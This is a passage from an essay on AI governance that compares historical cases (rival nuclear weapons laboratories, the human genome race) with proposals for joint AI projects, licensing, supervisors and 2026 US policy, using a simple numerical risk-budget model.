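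The case for competition grew stronger in 1956, when the US Navy wanted a missile that submarines could carry. Teller promised a much lighter warhead than existing ones, while Los Alamos was more cautious about what was possible. Livermore delivered the warhead, and the first submarine armed with the Polaris missile went on patrol in November 1960. Engineers later had to correct a safety device in early versions that turned brittle in storage and could have stopped the warhead from exploding. The warhead is still a good example of a second team succeeding with an idea that the established team had doubted.

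The government, as sponsor, also limited how much work the laboratories duplicated. The laboratories often competed in early studies of a new weapon, but it then usually assigned full development to one of them. This is close to what Nelson recommended for parallel projects.

The rivalry also had political drawbacks. In June 1957 Teller and Lawrence told President Eisenhower, who was considering a ban on nuclear tests, that more testing could produce "clean" bombs with little fallout. The second laboratory had added another group of respected scientists with a stake in continued testing. Competition at home also didn't replace the race with the Soviet Union, which opened its own second weapons laboratory in 1955.

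### One laboratory reviewing the other

A second weapons laboratory did not always catch the first one's mistakes. Livermore, the second laboratory, had been open for eighteen months when a Los Alamos device called Castle Bravo exploded in March 1954 with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected. They had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

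Review became more important after the United States stopped nuclear explosive testing in 1992. Designers could no longer settle an argument with a nuclear test, and had to rely on computer models, experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, and old test data. In the late 1990s the government had a Livermore team independently reassess the W76, a submarine warhead that Los Alamos had designed, and the laboratories have continued to review each other's work.

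The government came close to giving up this arrangement. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, recommended moving most of Livermore's weapons work to Los Alamos over several years. President Clinton decided that year to keep both laboratories, as part of a plan to maintain the weapons without tests. In 2015 a National Academies committee, in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*, judged that peer review was generally healthy but that real design competition had dwindled. This suggests that a sponsor can keep a second team to check the first one's work long after the two have stopped competing.

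This is the best historical evidence that a joint project could reduce e, the factor for weaker outside checking, by keeping a rival team inside the project. The laboratories had separate managers, separate computer codes and a long tradition of wanting to prove each other wrong. But they were not fully independent, because both relied on the same historical tests and worked with Sandia, a third laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts. A mistake in the test data or in Sandia's work could have misled both teams, much as one contractor's mistake affected four AI companies in 2026.

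Nuclear weapons laboratories differ from AI developers in two large ways. First, a Livermore physicist can check a Los Alamos warhead without building another arsenal, whereas checking a frontier model may require a second frontier model. Second, most of the danger from nuclear weapons came from governments that built, deployed and might use them, and a bomb design cannot copy itself or act without orders. Opening Livermore therefore added little of the kind of risk that a second frontier AI developer might add, so the case cannot be used to estimate the size of that risk.

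### The race to sequence the human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would do it in three years for a fraction of the cost.

The public project changed its timetable twice within a year. In the autumn of 1998 its leaders promised a rough draft by 2001 and a finished sequence by 2003. In March 1999 they brought the deadline for the draft forward to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000 and published them in February 2001. The public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan.

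Celera probably deserves some, but not all, of the credit for the acceleration. Faster sequencing machines came onto the market at about the same time, and both sides bought them. Two leaders of the public effort, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had also proposed a quicker and rougher approach several years earlier. Competition seems to have persuaded funders to accept that approach.

Speed reduced quality somewhat. The public draft of 2001 had about 150,000 gaps, and the version published in 2004 had 341. The project could safely publish early and repair the gaps later because an incomplete sequence endangers nobody. An AI developer that releases an unfinished system may not get the chance to fix it.

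Both projects sequenced the human genome, so much of their work overlapped. The public consortium divided the genome into large pieces, mapped them and sequenced each one, while Celera broke the whole genome into small fragments and reassembled them by computer. Celera also used the public data, which the consortium posted online every day. Waterston, Eric Lander and Sulston argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002) that Celera's published sequence was therefore not an independent test of its method. Celera's scientists disputed this. The public could not use Celera's data as freely, so Celera got most of the benefit of sharing.

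The public consortium, by contrast, duplicated little work, because its twenty institutions in six countries took responsibility for different parts of the genome. Agreement on who would do what mattered more than the number of organisations.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera sold access to its data and restricted how users could redistribute or commercialise them. The restrictions on each gene lasted only until the public project sequenced it and made it free for anyone to use, which it had done for every gene by 2003.

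The economist Heidi Williams used this accident of timing in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). She counted the scientific papers and diagnostic tests that followed from about 1,700 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001, and compared them with those for genes the public project had sequenced over the same period. She also examined what happened to individual genes when Celera's restrictions ended. Both methods suggested that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. The Celera genes still lagged in 2009, years after their data had become free.

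The comparison depends on the two groups of genes being equally promising to begin with. Williams found them similar on the characteristics that researchers could have known beforehand, but an unobserved difference could still account for part of the result. Her estimate also covers only part of Celera's effect. If the company's entry brought the public sequence forward by a year or two, that benefited every researcher and might outweigh the loss on 1,700 genes.

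The result also does not apply to every form of property right. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-on Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams found that patents on human genes had no important effect on later research. Patents make an invention public while limiting its use, whereas Celera's contracts limited access to the data themselves. Closed AI models are more like Celera's database, since outsiders can pay to use them but cannot study or modify the weights.

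If restrictions of this kind lowered the value of each frontier generation by a quarter, the five developers in the running example would obtain a benefit of about 1.9 instead of 2.5. But a joint project could restrict access too. With weaker outside checking (e = 1.5) and no power-concentration risk, it completes 3.33 generations, and losing a quarter of their value would reduce its benefit to 2.5. Five developers obtain the same benefit when they share their results freely, so the terms of access can matter as much as the number of developers.

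### Which premises the cases support

The reduction in sites holding smallpox virus supports the premise that fewer sites can reduce exposure to accidents, at least when the sites do similar work and somebody can find the undeclared ones. The weapons laboratories show that a second team can improve checking, even when both teams have the same sponsor, if each team's job includes reviewing the other's work. The genome race supports the premise that rivalry can speed up work while duplicating much of it. It also suggests that a publicly funded project's timetable can be slower than necessary until a competitor appears.

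None of the cases measures the probability of a catastrophe. The smallpox record gives a crude rate of outbreaks, but both outbreaks stayed small, and two are too few to show how often an outbreak would become an epidemic. The absence of a nuclear war is very weak evidence of how much a second design laboratory added to the danger, and no mistake in sequencing DNA could have caused a disaster. The cases can help assessors decide whether to raise or lower n, e, m and k in the running example, but they would need evidence about AI itself to decide by how much.

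## Arrangements between one project and many

Most proposals for AI combine elements of "one project" and "many developers". Smallpox virus and US nuclear weapons were also handled in mixed ways. The virus ended up at two sites, and the US government paid two rival laboratories to design its nuclear weapons. Each AI proposal would change some quantities in the running example but not others.

It is hard to tell from the names of these proposals which quantities they would change. Many people want a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states share machines too expensive for any one of them. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind the phrase and finds no consistent opinion about the form, function or purpose of such an organisation. Some people mean a public laboratory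 that would compete with American companies. Others mean an institute that tests other developers' models, or a single project that builds frontier AI for everybody. Of these, only the single project would lower n, the number of developers who take each risk, and a new public laboratory at the frontier would raise it.

### A sole lawful developer

A 2023 article in Time proposed the Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the world's only organisation permitted to pursue AGI. A global moratorium would stop everyone else from building AI with more than a set amount of computing power. Most AI research would continue under ordinary rules, just as most drug research does even though only high-security laboratories may handle lethal pathogens. MAGIC would share breakthroughs only after proving them safe, and would distribute the benefits among the signatory states.

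In the running example, MAGIC would reduce n to 1 and remove the risk of racing between developers. But it would do little to lower e, the factor for weaker outside checking, because nobody else could lawfully build a comparable model to test MAGIC's claims. The article also doesn't specify voting rules or who could dismiss the consortium's leaders. The world would have to accept a monopoly without knowing who would control it, so the extra risk from concentrated power, t, could be very large.

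### Merging late or in stages

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described a merger that would come only for the final steps to AGI. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him at Davos in January 2026, where an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. He said he thought so, and that he had long hoped for an international equivalent of CERN, in which the best scientists would take those steps together, with advice from philosophers, economists and social scientists. He added that even a pause by the whole West would be of no use unless the rest of the world accepted at least some minimum standards. The journalist Robert Wright remarked that it was easy for Hassabis to say he would support a pause, since nobody expects all the rivals to agree to one soon.

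A late merger would keep competition for the early generations and avoid repeating the most dangerous work. If each generation is riskier than the last, most of the duplicated risk lies in the later ones. But the project would get its monopoly when t was highest. The leading company would also have to give up its independence at the point where it was closest to winning.

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes a merger that starts earlier and grows. A former OpenAI employee, he wants a coalition of companies and countries to take four steps:

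1. Build chips and data centres secure enough to protect model weights against the most capable thieves.
2. Pool safety research, test one another's models, and agree on a plan for building more capable systems.
3. Pool computing power, engineers and technical secrets to build one system, or a small number of them, well beyond human ability.
4. Distribute weaker versions of the result around the world.

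No company would have to risk much at the start. One might commit 1 percent of its computing power, wait for a rival to do the same, and then raise its share to 3 percent. Members could also make pledges that take effect only once enough others have signed.

The first two steps would be worth taking even if the merger never happened. Better security lowers the chance of theft, and companies that test one another's models may find flaws the developer missed. But n falls only at the third step, and Brundage does not expect AI progress to stop before then. Suppose the five developers build one generation before they merge. With racing (k = 1.5), that generation uses 0.60 points of the 1 percent budget and yields a benefit of 1.5. If mutual testing continues after the merger and keeps e at 1.25, the joint project can complete another 1.6 generations with the remaining 0.40 points. The total benefit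 is 3.1, compared with 2.5 if they never merged and 4 if they had started a joint project with the same checks at once.

Brundage also wants a public debate about how much risk to accept, such as whether the next level of capability would justify a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The careful developer in the running example takes 2,000 times that risk with each generation.

He concedes that a badly designed project could make the concentration of power much worse. He proposes putting the AI in one place but spreading out the decisions about it. The public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour, high-stakes decisions would need approval from more parties, and randomly chosen people might make some of them. These checks depend on the members' willingness to keep them once the project holds most of the world's frontier computing power. Brundage also asks, but does not answer,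 how the members could wind the project down if it failed. By then the companies would have handed over their engineers and secrets, so raising n again would be much harder than lowering it had been.

### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has made the most detailed proposal for who would decide what. His Forethought paper *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first global network of communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries could join later.

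Members would need the organisation's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations. They would also have to let inspectors verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The organisation would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

Votes would follow equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, the other eight founders 15 percent between them, and countries in good standing 10 percent. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, although companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds. These include which company to hire, what values to give the AI, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. The United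 States could block any of these but would need about 15 more percentage points to pass one.

That protection would fail if companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted. The United States would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, enough to take major decisions alone. Under MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also require agreement from two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty omits this condition. Whether one government could choose the AI's values would therefore depend on which version the members signed.

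Two physical safeguards would back up the votes. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, can split an encryption key so that any six of nine holders can rebuild it, while five learn nothing about it. This would stop one government from using a stored copy of the weights alone. It would help less while the model was running, because the chips then need the decrypted weights.

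If any one of nine governments could use the switches alone, it could stop the project over an unrelated quarrel. If several had to agree, the country hosting half the data centres might seize those centres before the others acted. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. A milder version would give each founder its own share of the chips, which it could destroy if it thought the others were breaking the agreement.

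In the running example, the voting rules and safeguards are meant to lower t, and giving several governments access to the project might also keep e down. A temporary monopoly could lower the risk from each generation too, because the project could pause for a few months at a critical moment. The strongest objection is that the plan makes the most powerful member more powerful. MacAskill accepts that it under-represents most of humanity, but he assumes that no such project can succeed without the United States and that the United States would not settle for less control. The treaty is explicitly interim and requires a permanent arrangement by 2045, or within five years of AGI if that is sooner. However, it may last longer than intended, as the supposedly temporary smallpox repositories have.

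MacAskill has become less sure that any international project is desirable. His main hesitations were that the arrangement would be so unusual, that it might make poor, slow decisions, and that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less. Since first writing the note, he has also come to think it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI do what people intend. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly. If progress is gradual, there is less need for one organisation that can stop all development, and if companies solve the safety problem for profit, each additional developer repeating the work adds less risk.

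### One base model, several sellers

A project could also hold a monopoly on only part of the work. It would train the base model, the general system from which companies make their products, and check it for catastrophic dangers. The law would forbid it from doing anything else. Five or more companies would then adapt the model and compete to sell it.

Competition between the sellers would restore part of m, the extra value of having several developers. The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying, so t should fall. Skilled staff at the companies would also examine the model every day, which should lower e.

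But the project would still have the best AI before anybody else, and it would probably use that AI to help build the next model. The people who ran the project could misuse the AI without selling anything. The ban on other activities would be an ordinary law, and a government that wanted the project to do more could repeal it. The sellers would also add some risk, since a company can weaken a model's safeguards when adapting the model.

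### Rival teams and licensed developers

A single sponsor could fund two or three teams, as the US government did with Los Alamos and Livermore. In the running example, e and k would be low, because the sponsor could order the teams to slow down and review each other's systems. The value of t would hardly change, since one sponsor would still control all frontier AI. That sponsor could also close the second team to save money or silence it, which would turn the arrangement into an ordinary joint project without a vote.

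Governments could instead license a few independent companies and require them to share safety research. With three developers and the earlier assumptions (k = 1.5 and m = 1.36), the budget yields a benefit of 3. If sharing halved each developer's own risk, from 0.05 to 0.025 points, the benefit would rise to 4. But companies that use the same safety method may inherit the same flaw. If sharing only moved the 0.025 points from each developer's own risk into the common risk, the benefit would be 3.6. Sharing would still help because the developers' failures would overlap more, even though no developer was safer.

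Licences would also give a few firms control over a very valuable market. Those firms would have a strong incentive to argue that a fourth competitor was too dangerous. If they persuaded the regulator, they could charge high prices and put less effort into finding new ideas, and m would fall towards 1.

A more modest proposal is to add a cautious public developer to the private ones. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this can reduce racing, though only in some circumstances. A public laboratory would also train people who understood frontier AI and did not work for a company, which would help whoever had to check the private developers. But a sixth developer at the frontier would raise the risk of each generation from 0.40 to 0.45 points before accounting for racing, so total risk would fall only if k fell from 1.5 to below 1.33. A laboratory that stayed behind the frontier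 would avoid most of this added risk, but private developers would then have less reason to follow its example. The politicians who paid for it might also demand that it catch up.

### One supervisor for many developers

The running example assumes that somebody enforces the developers' shares of the budget. Proposals for a supervisor describe who could do this and how it might work.

One model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material and inspects sites without running any reactors. An equivalent for AI would set limits, inspect data centres and leave development to others. But the non-proliferation treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's full inspections and exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises. An AI inspectorate with the same exemption would not cover the United States and China, where nearly all frontier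 development takes place.

The other model is bank regulation. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that AI oversight resembles bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis, when supervisors examined individual banks and overlooked risks building up across all of them. He proposes that AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, which would pass them to specialists with plans ready. The coordinator would also look for shared weaknesses, such as an attack that works on two companies' models, and track what the companies have in common, including training data, cloud providers, testing tools and staff who move between them. No company can see these connections by itself, and anyone setting a global budget needs to know them to estimate the common risk c.

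Mehta would measure how much damage a misaligned model could do by multiplying its training computation by two factors between 0 and 1. One represents how independently the model can act, and the other how many systems and users it can reach. If a company raised a model's reach from 0.2 to 0.8, the model's score would quadruple and the company would have to accept stricter controls, such as isolation from the internet or more frequent audits. A separate measure counts the hours experts spend attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. In his example, an hour with full access to the model's weights counts five times as much as an hour with the public interface. Controls would tighten across the industry whenever capabilities advanced quickly, which should lower k.

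These measures would need changes to serve as a risk budget. The damage score is not a probability, so an assessor could not subtract it from a total of 1 percent. Both factors also compare a model with the most autonomous or widely used system at the time. If every company's models became more autonomous together, their autonomy scores would stay the same while the danger grew.

Mehta expects companies to manipulate the scores because banks did so, choosing favourable assumptions in their internal models to make their assets look safer. Regulators responded by barring a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives. Under the same rule, a developer whose generation carried 0.2 points of risk by the standard method could not claim less than 0.145 points.

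Companies may also capture a supervisor by lobbying it, shaping its rules and hiring its officials. Mehta suggests a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, disclosure of private meetings, and enough in-house expertise for the supervisor to check claims itself. The government may instead turn the supervisor against the companies. Officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, order companies to build back doors into their models, or punish those that fell out of favour. Mehta would limit what data the supervisor collects and make its powers expire unless legislators renew them. He warns that a less benign government could inherit a harmless voluntary reporting scheme unchanged.

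That risk belongs in t even with many developers, because a supervisor who could shut down any company might help a president take control of all of them.

Mehta also lists where the comparison with banks fails. Markets continuously reprice a bank's risk and accountants can audit its capital, but nobody can audit an AI's capabilities in the same way. If bank safeguards fail, a central bank can lend money to stop the panic, but no equivalent rescue exists once a misaligned AI has spread. He acknowledges that the scheme might therefore give false assurance, and wants to test it first with simulated incidents.

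### The designs in the running example

The table uses invented values for each arrangement. Any quantity not listed in the middle column keeps its earlier value. The last column shows how much more power-concentration risk an arrangement could add than five independent developers before its benefit fell to theirs, which is 2.5.

| Arrangement | Assumptions | Benefit | Break-even extra power risk |
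|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project from the start | e = 1.5 | 3.3 | 0.25 points |
| Merger after one generation | five developers, then a joint project with e = 1.25 | 3.1 | 0.15 points |
| One base model, five sellers | e = 1.25, each seller adds 0.02 points, m = 1.2 | 3.4 | 0.27 points |
| Two teams, one sponsor | k = 1.1, e = 1.25, m = 1.24 | 3.6 | 0.31 points |
| Three licensed developers | half of own risk becomes common, k = 1.5, m = 1.36 | 3.6 | 0.31 points |
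| Five developers and a public one | k = 1.25, m = 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.06 points |
| Five developers, stricter supervisor | k = 1.25, m = 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.17 points |

Small changes in the assumptions would reorder the list. If the two teams raced as hard as independent companies (k = 1.5), their benefit would fall from 3.6 to 2.6. The two teams and the three licensed developers have the same break-even, but the teams would probably come much closer to exceeding it because they answer to one sponsor.

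### Bringing in the United States and China

All the full joint projects require cooperation between countries that do not trust one another. MacAskill's treaty would let China buy shares and votes, but China would have no shutdown switch, hold no part of the weights and host no data centres. Any country that trained large models without permission would lose all AI-related trade. Those terms might suit a country with no AI industry, but China would be giving up its own frontier programme for a minority stake in an American-led one.

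The chip-making countries have more leverage over the United States. They could withhold equipment that American companies need or threaten to supply China instead. MacAskill thinks this could persuade the US government to share control, especially if governments believed that AGI was close. He admits that such threats are far from likely today.

Brundage hopes that China would join once it saw that the project was secure and open about most of its work. Amodei (2026) is more cautious in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He supports talks with China on AI safety and welcomed the incident hotline the two governments agreed on in September, but he also wants to keep export controls on chips and prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. These restrictions conflict with the aim of cooperation, because a government that cannot buy the best chips may suspect that a limit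 on computing power is meant to make its disadvantage permanent.

### Verifying compliance

Most of these proposals set their boundary at an amount of computing power, because large data centres are hard to hide. But the boundary has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over four years and less than 2 × 10^22 by the end of a ten-year budget, which is within reach of far more organisations. MacAskill's treaty allows the organisation to change the threshold, but each reduction would bring more laboratories under inspection and give them a reason to object.

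Counting chips also cannot show whether a permitted developer is being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) therefore proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with employee-like access, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. They would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI followed.

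In practice, evaluators have had less access than promised. Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies let evaluators in but withhold some of what an employee would see, to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. If American companies hesitate to open their files to American evaluators, governments will find it even harder to admit inspectors from a rival state.

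### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down may break the law even if their motives are good, because an agreement between rivals to release fewer or later products looks much like a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside the leading companies that working together would attract scrutiny from competition authorities at home and abroad, and says that Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation are allowed. Brundage notes that the law contains no exception for safety and expects that parts of his plan would need special permission from governments. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging".

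Some arrangements face greater legal obstacles than others. Companies that share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour do their customers little harm. But an agreement on how fast to advance, or on how to divide a risk budget, restricts competition directly. Companies would be much safer legally if a statute set the shares, because they would be obeying the law instead of making a deal. A merger of every leading developer would need the most explicit permission, probably from several governments.

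### What Washington has proposed

The White House accord of September 2026 avoids many of these difficulties because it is not binding. Two weeks before the accord, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry regulate itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* also says that democratic institutions, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI.

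The administration has since created new bodies but has shown little interest in binding limits. In October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said it would reach out to AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. A separate Justice Department task force is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the task force's six functions, which mostly concern investigations, prosecutions and the misuse of AI. It will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". None of the six functions involves a joint project or a limit on total risk. An executive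 order rules out mandatory licences for new models.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators from both parties might soon introduce a safety bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The power to block models would apply to one model at a time. A regulator that approved every model with a risk of up to 0.2 percent could approve fifty in ten years and, if their risks were independent, allow a total risk of almost 10 percent. To enforce a risk budget, the regulator would need to keep a running total of the risk from the models it approved.

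Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, comes closer to the arrangement with many developers and one supervisor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises its proposals for legislation. Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, independent testers would examine it, and the government could block it. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. In the running example, that wait should lower k while adding only a small delay. Waiting 90 days after each of five generations would take about fifteen months of the ten years. Amodei said that Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

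The most restrictive bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would halt work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. That threshold is a hundredth of the one in MacAskill's treaty. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would then need government authorisation to develop advanced models, and that the department could order them to modify or disconnect dangerous ones. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and calls for international agreements to stop other countries from building it. It would therefore allow licensed developers but set a risk budget of zero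 for the most capable systems. The Senate and House versions both went to committee, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January.
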